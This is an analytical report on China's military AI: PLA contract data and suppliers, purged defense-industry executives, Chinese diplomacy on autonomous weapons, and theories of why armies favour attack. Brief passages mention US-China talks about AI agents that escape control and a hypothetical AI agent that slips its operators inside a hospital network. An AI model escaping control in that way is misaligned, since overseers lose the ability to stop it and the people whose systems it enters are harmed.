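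PIESAT, which is listed on the Shanghai stock exchange, makes software for satellite images and simulated combat. It won $572,622 for a system that combines big-data analysis with AI, and also works with CETC and CASC. JOUAV, a drone maker with customers in 40 countries, won 12 contracts, mostly for drones and related equipment.

Universities do some of the more advanced work. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a huge state research organization, and its affiliates won 92 contracts, two more than CETC, but they were worth only $19.8 million. The "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities under the industry ministry, won 114. One of them, Harbin Engineering University, is developing a way for swarms of underwater drones to reorganize their missions while staying in formation.

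Civilian universities win such contracts too. Tsinghua won seven, including one for software that generates false targets to challenge a drone's AI. East China Normal University won five, including one for software that helps uncrewed vehicles interpret their surroundings. An Australian research institute had rated East China Normal's links to the defense sector as low risk.

The study describes these newcomers as an "emerging" class of suppliers. They now win many contracts, but the data begin in 2023 and cannot show whether the newcomers' share has grown. The vendors' ages do not show this either, because young technology companies multiplied across the Chinese economy in the same years. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether fusion policy is responsible.

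### Commercial models and American chips

The award data end in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek became famous worldwide. The study's search terms include "large language model" and the name of Huawei's PanGu models, but not DeepSeek or Qwen, Alibaba's model family. The PLA's requests to suppliers in 2025, such as the one for a cyber training system, are better evidence that it uses DeepSeek.

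Even a perfect record of contracts would miss much of this use. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, and Alibaba has done so for many Qwen models, so a military unit can install them without buying anything from either company. If the unit pays a small software company to install them, the award notice names only that company. Of the 338 vendors in CSET's study, only five were in Zhejiang, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are headquartered. This suggests the army was buying little directly from the province's AI industry, but it doesn't show how many units run the industry's models.

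An award notice is good evidence that the army chose a supplier, but it does not prove that the product worked. American accusations usually go further and rest on evidence that outsiders cannot examine. CETC's Nanjing institute, for example, has five public PLA contracts. In December 2022 the US government added it to the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organizations. Officials said the institute was active in developing, making and acquiring AI chips for military modernization, a claim for which outsiders have only the officials' word.

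Companies have rejected some of the accusations. When Washington put Zhipu on the same list in January 2025 for advancing China's military modernization, the company said the decision had no factual basis. Alibaba dismissed a White House memo that became public in November 2025 and accused the company of helping the Chinese military against American targets. A developer that publishes its weights could truthfully deny working for the army even if the army used its models every day. Showing that the developer was involved would require evidence of a contract, an order or technical help.

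Some press accounts also claim more than the contracts prove. Defense One's *The big threat left out of Xi’s parade* (2025) cites CSET's finding that the vast majority of nontraditional vendors and research institutions are not under US sanctions, and concludes that China is trying to trick foreign consumers into buying products that strengthen its army. But a vendor may be unsanctioned only because Washington has never looked at it, and JOUAV's foreign sales do not show why the army buys its drones.

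The PLA still wants American-designed chips, as its request for sixteen Nvidia H100s and its disguised purchases show. Small vendors could help it get them, since an unknown company attracts less attention than CETC. Being off the sanctions lists helps these vendors only a little, because American controls on the most advanced chips apply to buyers throughout China. It probably helps them more with ordinary components, foreign investment and research partnerships. After a congressional report in 2024, the University of Michigan ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong, and UC Berkeley ended one with Tsinghua.

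### The executives expelled in October 2026

Xi spent years promoting officials from the defense industry before he began removing them. The Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Jinping Has Further Boosted the Military-Industrial Group of China* described them as unusually cohesive, with similar education and careers, and as a potential faction within the party. Such a group might have pushed for a military AI program from inside the civilian government.

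The Fifth Plenum confirmed the expulsion of several of its members from the party. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc khai trừ 16 tướng lĩnh khỏi đảng*, which drew on the *South China Morning Post*, lists four former conglomerate leaders:

- Yuan Jie, chairman of CASIC
- Zhang Zhongyang, general manager of CASC
- Wen Gang, chairman of CSSC
- Yu Jianfeng, chairman of the China National Nuclear Corporation

All four had already lost their jobs, although reports disagree about when. Báo Mới dates their dismissals to around 2024. The Tribune's *CCP expels 33 Central Committee members as Xi Jinping's purge deepens* says Yu disappeared only after the Lunar New Year of 2025, but it relies on The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the party.

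Two former deputy directors of the fusion office, Jin Zhuanglong and Lei Fanpei, were also expelled, according to The Tribune's *Displeased by spotty obedience, Xi continues culling party leaders* (2026). The plenum's communiqué confirms both expulsions but lists only names, so the link to the fusion office rests on press reports. Neither man formally headed the office, because that job goes to the executive vice premier.

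Jin's fall matters more for AI than those of the missile and shipbuilding executives. Caixin's *China Names New MIIT Head After Corruption Probe of Predecessor* (2022) called him a top aerospace expert when he took over the industry ministry. That ministry supervises the Seven Sons, oversees the defense industry and helps regulate AI, so few officials were better placed to connect civilian developers with the army. He lost his post as the ministry's party secretary in February 2025, and Lianhe Zaobao notes that the authorities have never said what he did.

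The plenum also expelled Zhao Xiaozhe, who had helped lead the army's own technology advisory body, the CMC's Science and Technology Commission. Báo Mới calls him the commission's former head, while World Journal's *5中全會「大清洗」34人 除黨籍數創文革來新高 胡春華露面* calls him a deputy head.

Graft in weapons buying could plausibly explain the conglomerate cases, given the scandals in the Rocket Force and the equipment department. But given the official silence, the reason could also be political, especially if Xi had come to see these officials as a faction. He has not removed them all, since Zhang Guoqing, who once ran NORINCO, is still the vice premier overseeing the industry ministry. Still, after these expulsions, anyone from the defense industry who sought control of the AI labs would have fewer allies and more reason to fear Xi's suspicion.

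### Does buying give the army a hold?

The PLA has power over many of the small vendors because they could not easily replace its money. They may depend on follow-on contracts and the subsidies that come with being a registered military supplier. The PLA can tell such a company what to build and go to a competitor if the company refuses. CETC also depends on the PLA, but the PLA would struggle to replace the CETC institutes that build its command systems.

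The frontier labs depend much less on the army's money. DeepSeek's first funding round brought in almost 14 times the published value of all the AI awards in CSET's two years of data. Even if secret contracts were worth several times as much as the public ones and DeepSeek won them all, they would bring in less than that round. A paper from Britain's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, cited by Defense One, found that Chinese AI companies have more freedom than other companies in what they build, how they raise money and whom they hire. It argues that the state influences these companies more by shaping their environment than by directing them through ownership or funding.

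The PLA may have more influence over AI labs than the value of its contracts suggests. If it builds its command systems around one lab's models, it will care about that lab's next version, and it can tell the party that national security requires giving the army a say in the design. Even a lab that could safely ignore an army contract could not ignore an instruction from the party. But the army would be relying on the party's power over the lab, and the party could limit or withdraw that support.

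The army's position could change if Chinese labs stopped publishing their weights. A unit would then need a contract, or an order from above, to get a copy of a new model. Either would put officers in direct contact with the developers, and the officers could ask for military features or early access. The export controls that Beijing proposed in October 2026 could lead labs to stop publishing, because labs that could no longer release weights worldwide might also stop releasing them at home. Controls that gave civilian ministries more power over AI might therefore also bring the army closer to AI developers.

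## China's diplomatic positions on military AI set against its army's practice

Unlike the United States and Russia, China has publicly supported a ban on some autonomous weapons. But its proposed ban is so narrow that the PLA would probably not have to give up any weapon it is known to want. China's diplomats have also made broader promises, above all that humans will stay in control of military AI. Those promises would restrict the PLA more, but nobody outside China can check whether it keeps them.

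### Ten years of positions

States negotiate over autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty restricting arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. China supported a binding protocol on lethal autonomous weapons in a 2016 paper, *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation*. It warned that such weapons would make wars less costly and easier to start, and therefore more frequent.

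China's next paper, in April 2018, did not repeat its earlier support for a protocol and defined lethal autonomous weapons very narrowly. But a few days later, its delegation announced that it wanted to negotiate a ban. It told the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) that the ban should cover the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development or production. Kania (2018) pointed out in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the day of the announcement.

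In December 2021, China made its first proposal on military AI as a whole. The Foreign Ministry's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) contains most of the promises that Chinese diplomats still repeat, including those to keep weapons under human control and not to pursue "absolute military advantage". In 2022, China returned to autonomous weapons and proposed that states ban "unacceptable" ones and regulate "acceptable" ones.

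China has been less willing to sign texts that other governments drafted. It joined the call to action at the first summit on responsible military AI, in The Hague in February 2023, but did not endorse the more detailed blueprint that about 60 countries, including the United States, backed in Seoul in September 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the final document, and China and the United States declined. China also abstained when the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, by 152 votes to four, in December 2023.

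The most specific commitment came in November 2024, when Xi and Joe Biden, then the American president, agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported the agreement. It covers only that decision, so the Rocket Force could keep to it and still let AI sort warning data, rank targets and recommend a launch.

Two documents from November 2025 added little to China's position. The State Council's white paper on arms control repeated the call for prudent and responsible military use of AI. In a *Working paper* (2025) for the CCW, China called the convention the most appropriate forum and asked states to balance military needs against humanitarian concerns, but it proposed no new limits on autonomous weapons.

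A year later, the CCW's members met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a binding treaty. China was among the states that said they supported or were open to a new protocol, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), summarizing a report in The Guardian. Russia led the objections, and on November 21 the conference settled for a weaker mandate. Government experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

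China's support may not have meant much, because a government can be willing to discuss a protocol while planning to keep it weak. The Guardian also listed European states as willing, yet it named Britain, France and Germany among the countries that resisted a binding law.

### Five conditions and two weapons

The 2018 definition shows how weak a Chinese-designed ban might be. China listed five features of a lethal autonomous weapon:

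1. **Lethality.** It carries a payload sufficient to kill.
2. **Autonomy.** No human intervenes or exercises control during the entire process of executing a task.
3. **Impossibility of termination.** Once it has started, nobody can stop it.
4. **Indiscriminate effect.** It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. **Evolution.** It learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond what humans expected.

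In its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), China used almost the same list to define unacceptable weapons, and suggested banning those with all five features.

Two examples help show how this would apply. The first is a hypothetical loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. It hunts enemy radars and needs no approval for each attack, but its crew can call it off by radio. The second is a swarm of 96 armed drones, the most that one operator of the Atlas system can control. The operator chooses an area and a type of vehicle to attack, the drones divide the targets among themselves, and the operator can order them home.

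| Condition | Loitering munition | Drone swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Met | Met |
| Autonomy | Arguable: people launch it, but it searches and attacks by itself | Arguable: the operator sets the task, and the drones do the rest |
| Impossibility of termination | Not met: the crew can call it off | Not met: the operator can recall it |
| Indiscriminate effect | Not met: it attacks only radars | Not met: it attacks only one type of vehicle |
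| Evolution | Not met: its software is fixed | Not met: it plans new routes but gains no new abilities |

Neither weapon would be banned, because a weapon must have all five features to be covered. Removing the radio link would not change this, since both weapons would still choose among targets and neither would learn in flight. The ban would apply only to a machine that kills indiscriminately, cannot be stopped and keeps acquiring abilities its owners did not foresee. It is hard to see why an army would want one, and the laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate attacks.

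The 2022 paper could make the ban even narrower. China wrote that the features of an unacceptable weapon "should include but not limited to" the five. If negotiators added a sixth and still required a weapon to have all of them, the ban would cover even fewer weapons. China also named as a model the protocol on blinding lasers, which prohibits states from using or transferring such lasers but not from developing them.

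Seven European states, including France and Germany, also wanted to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*. Their ban would cover lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, even if they were neither indiscriminate nor capable of learning. Under it, a loitering munition that nobody could call off might well be illegal.

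A weapon can fail China's test for acceptable weapons without meeting its definition of unacceptable ones, and China proposed no rule for weapons in this gap. An acceptable weapon must always be under human control, and humans must be able to suspend it at any time. Without its radio link, the loitering munition would fall into the gap. So might a swarm that keeps searching after jamming has cut it off from its operator, which researchers at the army's own university said their drones could do. For acceptable weapons, China would let each country decide on its own measures, which would leave the PLA to supervise itself.

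PLA officers have used a broader definition than the diplomats' among themselves. Their 2011 dictionary of military terms defines an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. Both weapons in the table would qualify. Kania thought the difference might reveal a gap between the diplomats' approach and the army's, although the two definitions did not have to match because the dictionary defines a different term.

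### Four promises compared with practice

The 2021 position paper is more useful than the proposed ban for judging the PLA, because its promises apply to military AI in general. China addressed them to all countries, which includes China itself.

| Commitment | Evidence for | Evidence against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans control weapons and can suspend them at any time | The army's newspaper insists that commanders make the final decision | Officers propose automating the whole kill chain; researchers test swarms that keep searching under jamming | Credible for major operations, doubtful for individual strikes |
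| No pursuit of absolute military advantage | Purchases focus on countering particular American strengths | A professor at a PLA university describes a strategy of creating a "new generational gap" | Too vague to test |
| AI is never a tool to start a war or pursue hegemony | China has not fought a war since the 1970s | The PLA is buying AI that would help it attack early in a war over Taiwan | Untested, and Beijing would probably exempt Taiwan |
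| Self-restraint in research and no premature use | Researchers keep their "AI commander" in the laboratory | The air force ran a contest for autonomous swarms; the army has sought AI from suppliers in thousands of notices | Little sign of restraint in research, some in use |

The first promise is the most believable, because it suits the party. Kania argues that the PLA prizes centralized control and is reluctant to give much freedom even to human subordinates, let alone machines. Any general who let software start a major operation would be taking a decision that belongs to Xi. But Kania also thinks the PLA is fairly comfortable with having a human "on" the loop, who supervises a weapon and can intervene, rather than "in" the loop, who approves each attack. Someone supervising 96 drones could not examine every target before the drones struck.

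A bid for dominance would break the second and third promises. China gives up little by opposing "absolute" advantage while the United States leads in AI, because the leader has the most to give up. The promise would become hard to keep only if Chinese labs moved ahead, and China has never explained how large a lead would count as absolute.

In the third promise, from the same passage, China opposes using AI to undermine the sovereignty and territorial security of "other countries". This leaves a clearer gap, because Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and could use AI in an invasion while claiming to have kept the promise. The promise might still make it harder for Beijing to justify an attack on Japan or the Philippines, but only because breaking it would be embarrassing.

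Purchase notices show that the PLA has explored AI for targeting, cyberattacks and submarine hunting despite the fourth promise. Although there are thousands of these notices, they do not prove that the PLA broke the promise, because China did not define self-restraint and many of the notices concern routine software. The army's caution about using AI may owe more to its doubts about the software than to diplomatic promises.

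### Who can bind the army?

Li Song, China's ambassador for disarmament affairs, presented the 2021 proposal in Geneva, according to Xinhua (2021). He represents the foreign ministry, which is part of the State Council and does not command the PLA. PLA officers may well have helped draft the text, but the ministry cannot order the CMC to follow it.

Xi can make a diplomatic promise binding on every PLA unit by turning it into a military regulation. The public might not learn of it, since most such regulations are secret, and the Rocket Force scandal suggests that officers might not obey it.

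China's record on other agreements is mixed. Kania cites research by the political scientist Iain Johnston showing that China after Mao accepted some arms control treaties that limited its own forces. On cyber operations, however, Beijing denounced American "hegemonism" while the Strategic Support Force was building up its ability to attack. In 2017, China reportedly helped block a UN report on information security by rejecting the final text. The treaties suggest that diplomats can bind the PLA when the top leader wants them to. A position paper has no legal force, so it is much weaker evidence that the leader wants this.

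### The dialogue with Washington

China's talks with the United States on AI have so far been mainly civilian. In September 2026, Chinese and US trade negotiators also discussed AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later, Xi visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said a meeting would take place by November. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but continued to use the term "artificial intelligence".

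US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the agenda could include AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that in November he added the testing of advanced models before release and ways of keeping human judgment "firmly in command" of the technology. These are mostly questions about frontier labs. It makes sense for civilians to handle them if civilians control the labs, but this focus also means the talks might barely touch the PLA's own systems.

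The incident channel could still involve the army. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. The consultant Paul Triolo points out that each government would first need rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents at home. Getting the PLA to report its own incidents to civilian officials is harder. If the Cyberspace Force lost control of an AI agent inside an American hospital's network, the civilians running the channel could not warn Washington until the army told them.

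Xi and Trump went further when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, at least in the American account. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. He also described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule against launching a "major military operation" without a human. The broad version would rule out automatically assigning weapons to targets, while the narrow one would allow a commander to start an operation and leave every later strike to software.

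China's account, as reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), does not settle which version is right. It quotes Xi as wanting to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but it does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons was firmer because both sides reported the same commitment. If only one side has described an understanding, the other could easily deny it in a crisis.

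Still, Xi's personal involvement makes Shenzhen more significant than another paper in Geneva. He is the one person who could make the PLA comply with the broad version, if he did agree to it. New rules for order-dispatch systems, or a change in how *PLA Daily* writes about them, would be early signs that he had told his officers about it.

### Restraint, propaganda or a hedge

Some evidence suggests that Chinese diplomats mean what they say. In 2016 China warned that autonomous weapons would make war more likely, not an obvious argument for a government interested only in better weapons. According to a forum post, *China's position on autonomous weapons*, China still endorsed a legally binding instrument in 2018, when it proposed its "somewhat narrow" definition of these weapons. Its diplomats may have kept the definition narrow to protect the PLA's options, but they may also have wanted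 a ban that reluctant powers could accept.

A more cynical explanation is that China wants credit for restraint without having to limit its own forces. The Takshashila Institution's *Behind Beijing's proposal to regulate military applications of AI* concludes that Beijing wanted to present itself as a responsible international player. Kania adds a military motive, since PLA writers treat international law as a means of "legal warfare", in which one side uses legal arguments to restrict its enemy. A campaign against killer robots could put more pressure on democracies, where voters and engineers can object to weapons programs, than on China.

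Propaganda does not fully explain China's positions. The Seoul blueprint was not binding, so China could have endorsed it for good publicity and then ignored it. Its refusal suggests that someone in Beijing took even non-binding wording seriously, or disliked a process that American allies led. But sincerity does not easily explain why China demands that a weapon meet all five conditions, or why it exempts development.

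Hedging explains China's record better than either alternative. China may be keeping its options open until it knows whether it will lead or trail in autonomous weapons. A narrow ban would let it join a treaty later without giving up much now, and an abstention offends few governments. But almost any mix of votes would fit hedging. The Geneva talks, which run until 2028, offer a better test. If China accepted a ban on any weapon that lacks human control, or one that covered development as well as use, it would be accepting a real limit on the PLA.

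### The American comparison

The United States has a similar gap between its diplomatic positions and its military practice. In 2018, it joined Russia, Britain, France and Israel in rejecting any negotiation of new law on autonomous weapons. In November 2026, it again opposed binding rules, along with Russia and Israel, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cited Reuters. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Americans, unlike the Russians, were at least looking for a compromise.

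American practice is also ahead of China's in at least one respect, because the United States has used AI-enabled targeting in a large war. According to The Guardian, American forces hit over 1,000 Iranian targets within the war's first day. The newspaper also cited investigative reporting that they aim for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. At that rate, a single officer would have less than four seconds for each decision. Frudd reports that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, less than two months before the Shenzhen meeting.

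China's behavior in talks on military AI is weak evidence that the PLA is unusually aggressive. A great power that wants AI weapons and dislikes outside limits would act much as China has, whoever controlled its army. In its stated positions, China has been more open to a treaty than the United States.

The larger difference is that outsiders can check the U.S. military's weapons against a published policy. In 2023, the Pentagon published a revised directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The phrase is vague, but Congress and the press can ask whether a weapon complies with it. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human accountability and skills as the armed forces adopt AI, though neither has passed. The PLA has no comparable public directive, and China's legislators do not challenge Xi over how the army uses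 its weapons.

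## Whether military organizations push AI toward attack, in theory

Some political scientists argue that armies lean toward attack because of how they work as organizations, whichever government they serve. If so, the more control the PLA had over AI, the more aggressively China would use it. These theories draw mostly on Europe before the world wars and on the Cold War. They give fairly good reasons to expect the PLA to build AI that strikes early once a war has begun or looks certain, but weaker reasons to expect its generals to talk Xi into a war.

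### Four reasons to prefer attack

Armies spend most of their time at peace, cannot rehearse war realistically, and prepare to meet an enemy who will try to ruin their plans. Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* uses organization theory, alongside balance-of-power theory, to explain how Britain, France and Germany prepared to fight between the world wars. In the organizational argument, officers reduce uncertainty by agreeing on a doctrine, a set of principles for how to fight, and practicing it until it becomes routine. Attacking suits this approach because an attacker chooses the time and place and can carry out the plan he has practiced, while a defender has to react.

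An offensive strategy can also justify a bigger budget. Van Evera (2001) points out in *Militarism* that most officers have only one possible employer and compete for few senior posts, so their careers depend on the growth of their service. In the 1950s, the US Air Force favored a strategy of destroying Soviet nuclear forces, which required the service to have a large nuclear force. The Army and Navy accepted a strategy of simple retaliation that needed far fewer weapons.

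The other two motives are prestige and autonomy. Officers have more to offer a government if they can promise a quick victory rather than a stalemate, and a complicated plan of attack gives them a reason to keep politicians out of the details. In *The Ideology of the Offensive*, the political scientist Jack Snyder describes the French army's strategy before 1914 as an "institutional defense". Its officers believed that only long-serving troops could attack well, so a strategy of attack helped them resist politicians who wanted to rely on reservists.

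Van Evera argues that soldiers want civilians to fund military forces, not to use them, and he rejects the older claim that soldiers simply like war. But an army that exaggerates foreign threats and the ease of conquest to win funding may persuade civilians to fight. It may also come to believe its own arguments, or adopt plans that make a crisis harder to stop.

The main example is the First World War. Snyder (1984), in *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive*, argues that entrenchment and accurate fire gave defenders an advantage that should have made Europe very stable. Instead, the powers planned to attack, so each feared invasion. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, recounts how the French general Ferdinand Foch tried to prove that better guns favored the attacker. He reasoned that if 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers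 fire 1,000 more bullets a minute, and if everyone fires ten times a minute, they fire 10,000 more. Foch ignored that the defenders would be in trenches and the attackers in the open.

PLA officers could misjudge AI in the same way. Software that finds ships in satellite images would help China sink an American carrier, but it would also help Taiwan and the United States find a Chinese invasion fleet. If officers already prefer to attack, they may plan around using the software against carriers and neglect the danger to their own fleet.

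### Preventive war and accidents

A preemptive war starts when one side strikes because it sees an advantage in moving first. A preventive war starts when one side expects to grow weaker and decides to fight before that happens. Sagan, in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, accepts that officers may be no keener than civilians on using force in general, but gives five reasons why they look more favorably on preventive war:

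1. Officers choose a military career and then absorb its outlook, including the belief that war is inevitable in the long run.
2. Their training teaches them to define victory as defeating the enemy, with little weight on diplomatic or moral costs.
3. They prefer offensive doctrines and decisive operations.
4. They plan step by step, so the war gets more attention than what follows it.
5. They regard the postwar world as the politicians' job.

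Sagan's best evidence is that in mid-1954, a study group under the Joint Chiefs of Staff favored deliberately starting a war with the Soviet Union before it had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten the American mainland. President Eisenhower, a former general, asked a group of officers that June, "Gain such a victory, and what do you do with it?" Sagan considers the United States a hard test for his theory because civilian control of its military was strong, and he expects worse where such control is weak.

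In the early 1960s, the US Joint Chiefs thought a conventional strike on China's nuclear sites was feasible and also recommended considering nuclear weapons. Civilian officials first asked Moscow to take part or at least to acquiesce. After it refused, they decided against an attack because they feared Soviet retaliation, not on moral grounds.

AI could revive the same reasoning. A general who expected the United States to gain a decisive lead in AI within two years might argue for fighting over Taiwan now. If China were ahead, he might argue for using the lead before it disappeared. Both arguments assume he can tell how large the lead is, which would be much harder than counting missiles.

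Sagan also explains how militaries cause accidents. He builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. During the Cuban missile crisis, officers at a base in Montana rigged their missiles so they could launch them without outside approval. Investigators later received altered evidence. In the same crisis, a radar operator loaded a test tape of a simulated attack, and control room officers thought a missile was about to hit Florida.

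Extra safeguards can make matters worse. The US Air Force kept a bomber circling over its warning radar in Greenland to confirm whether an attack had happened. The bomber carried nuclear weapons, so if it had crashed and they had detonated, commanders would have received false confirmation of a Soviet strike. A PLA headquarters that added a second AI model to check the first could create a similar problem if both were trained on the same faulty data.

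Sagan found that China's military had its own organizational habits. In the 1970s, officers of the Second Artillery, now the Rocket Force, kept asking for more missiles but not for better protection for those they had. Effective camouflage and cave bases came only after Mao approved a weapons institute's report in 1975. In October 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, Marshal Nie Rongzhen had a missile with a live nuclear warhead fired 800 kilometers across China. He knew the risks but wanted a visible success to protect the weapons program from radicals.

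### Armies that did not want to attack

In *Imagining war*, Kier denies that armies inherently prefer attack. She argues that an army's culture, meaning its officers' shared view of the world and their work, determines how it responds to limits set by civilians. After French politicians cut conscription to one year in 1928, the army concluded that one-year conscripts could fight only on the defensive. Before 1914, much the same belief about short-service troops had supported a strategy of attack and helped officers argue for a professional army.

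In *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940*, Porch disputes Kier's claim that French and British doctrine led to defeat in 1940 and blames poor execution instead. His objection does little to weaken her explanation of how armies choose a doctrine.

Soldiers have also tried to restrain civilians. Germany's generals were much more cautious than its Nazi leaders before the Second World War. Italy's chief of staff advised Mussolini against war in 1940, and the Soviet military leadership opposed the intervention in Afghanistan. Van Evera himself cites these cases. He finds that soldiers and civilians think similarly about going to war when he excludes armies that had absorbed their own propaganda, though he describes this as a rough tally, not a full survey. He finds only two full-blown cases of militarism, Germany before 1914 and imperial Japan.

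Even the German case is in dispute. According to *The New History of World War I*, newer evidence strongly suggests that German leaders provoked the war to dominate Europe and knew that it would almost certainly be long and bloody. If so, they did not go to war because a cult of the offensive had led them to expect an easy victory. Chinese leaders who wanted dominance badly enough could likewise pursue it without their generals misleading them about how difficult and bloody it would be.

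### The four motives inside the PLA

**Uncertainty** probably affects the PLA more than most armies. It has not fought a major war since the 1970s, and its own writers complain about officers who cannot judge a situation or handle surprises. Such officers would be more comfortable with a rehearsed opening strike than with days of improvisation. Shared command adds to the attraction, because a commander who acts without consulting his party committee must explain himself to it later, which is frightening after the purges. He would have less to explain if Xi had approved the plan in advance.

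But the same uncertainty gives officers reasons to avoid war. A commander who has exaggerated his unit's readiness does not want a war to expose him. He may therefore support an offensive plan and still hope nobody orders it.

Budgets still matter in the PLA, but its officers have far fewer people to persuade. They need the approval of Xi, who decides on major weapons projects, but not that of voters or an independent legislature. Van Evera thinks democracies are less prone to militarism because open debate exposes an army's exaggerations. In China, no independent press can publicly challenge the officers' estimate of the American threat, though the intelligence services might do so in private.

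**Prestige** depends heavily on the leader. When he promotes officers for loyalty, they have reason to want what he wants, so their attitude to risk reflects his more than any preference of the army's own. If Xi demands an army that can take Taiwan, ambitious officers will promise him one, but many of them would praise caution if he demanded it. Political commissars strengthen this effect by watching for departures from party policy.

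**Autonomy** is the hardest of the four aims to pursue openly. Xi has purged generals for allegedly violating the chairman responsibility system, so it would be dangerous for officers to ask to run AI without interference. They can still gain some freedom by hiding information, as the Rocket Force's leaders did for years. Such secrecy would protect faulty AI systems as well as corrupt contracts. Van Evera writes in his 2018 lecture notes, published by MIT OpenCourseWare, that organizations tend to deter or destroy the units that evaluate their performance. The PLA might therefore shut down a laboratory that tested its targeting software honestly.

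China meets some of the conditions that Van Evera says make a country prone to militarism, but not others. It is a great power without strong allies, faces a powerful rival and has no free debate, all of which raise the risk. But it gives the army little autonomy and keeps it out of party politics, which lowers the risk. Van Evera does not say how much each condition counts, so his list does not settle how prone China is overall.

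Sagan's account of accidents is easier to apply to the PLA. He argues that when rulers fear a coup and promote officers for loyalty, their armies manage a nuclear deterrent less well. He also describes how operators learn not to report accidents because leaders blame them. An officer in a purged army has more to lose by admitting that his software misidentified a ship. Party control may therefore weaken the army's reasons for wanting war but make accidents more likely.

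### Rival services

Competition among services could restore some of the push toward attack that party control removes. In Japan between the wars, the army wanted to confront the Soviet Union in the north, while the navy wanted to advance south and risk a clash with the United States. Each service favored the enemy that best justified its budget. A Japanese admiral said in 1934 that even war with the United States would be acceptable "if it will get us a budget".

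China's services have similar incentives. An invasion of Taiwan would need a large Army and many landing ships, a missile campaign would favor the Rocket Force, and a distant blockade would favor the Navy. The services' headquarters still handle equipment, so they have a natural reason to compete over weapons and software. A service can do this without seeking independence from the party, because it only has to persuade Xi that its AI would hit more targets than another service's.

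The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, sees competition for money among the US armed services as one source of new military ideas. In China, such competition might speed up the adoption of AI and leave less time for testing. A service chief who waited for better evidence could lose a program to a rival who made a bolder claim.

Rival services also have reason to expose one another's exaggerations. The US Army was the service most willing to accept evidence that bombing had limits, and it was more open than the others to restrictions on the Air Force's and Navy's long-range nuclear weapons. In the PLA, the Cyberspace Force would gain from a strategy of attacking foreign networks, but the Information Support Force defends the PLA's networks and would gain if leaders worried more about defense. Competition therefore pushes AI toward attack only if Xi rewards attack, and it would push the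 other way if he funded resilient networks and reliable tests.

### Fravel and the first shot

China's main military strategies are called strategic guidelines. The Central Military Commission issues them to direct how the PLA fights, trains and organizes its forces, according to Asian Review of Books' *Active Defense*. Fravel (2018), in *Shifts in Warfare and Party Unity*, counts nine since 1949. The 1956, 1980 and 1993 guidelines brought major changes.

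Fravel attributes these changes to two conditions. First, the way other countries fight has to shift, so that the existing strategy no longer fits the wars China might face. Second, the party has to be united, which he told The Diplomat (2019) means that its top leaders agree on basic policies. A united party leaves much of military affairs to senior officers, who can then revise the strategy. During the Cultural Revolution, political strife kept China from responding to external threats, according to MIT's *The (evolving) art of war*.

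This history fits poorly with the theory of offensive bias. Senior officers had considerable influence over the strategies of 1956 and 1980, yet both prepared China to resist invasion, first by the United States and then by the Soviet Union. However, the PLA was a weak army facing a superpower and had little choice, so these cases do not show what a strong PLA with a lead in AI would prefer.

Fravel's account also suggests that a major AI strategy may have to wait. Foreign wars are already providing the first condition, a change in how wars are fought, and Xi's dominance may count as the second, party unity. But party leaders must trust their generals to delegate strategy to them, and Xi has removed most of the people who would normally draft a new one. He could order a change himself, but the strategy would then be a poor guide to what his officers wanted.

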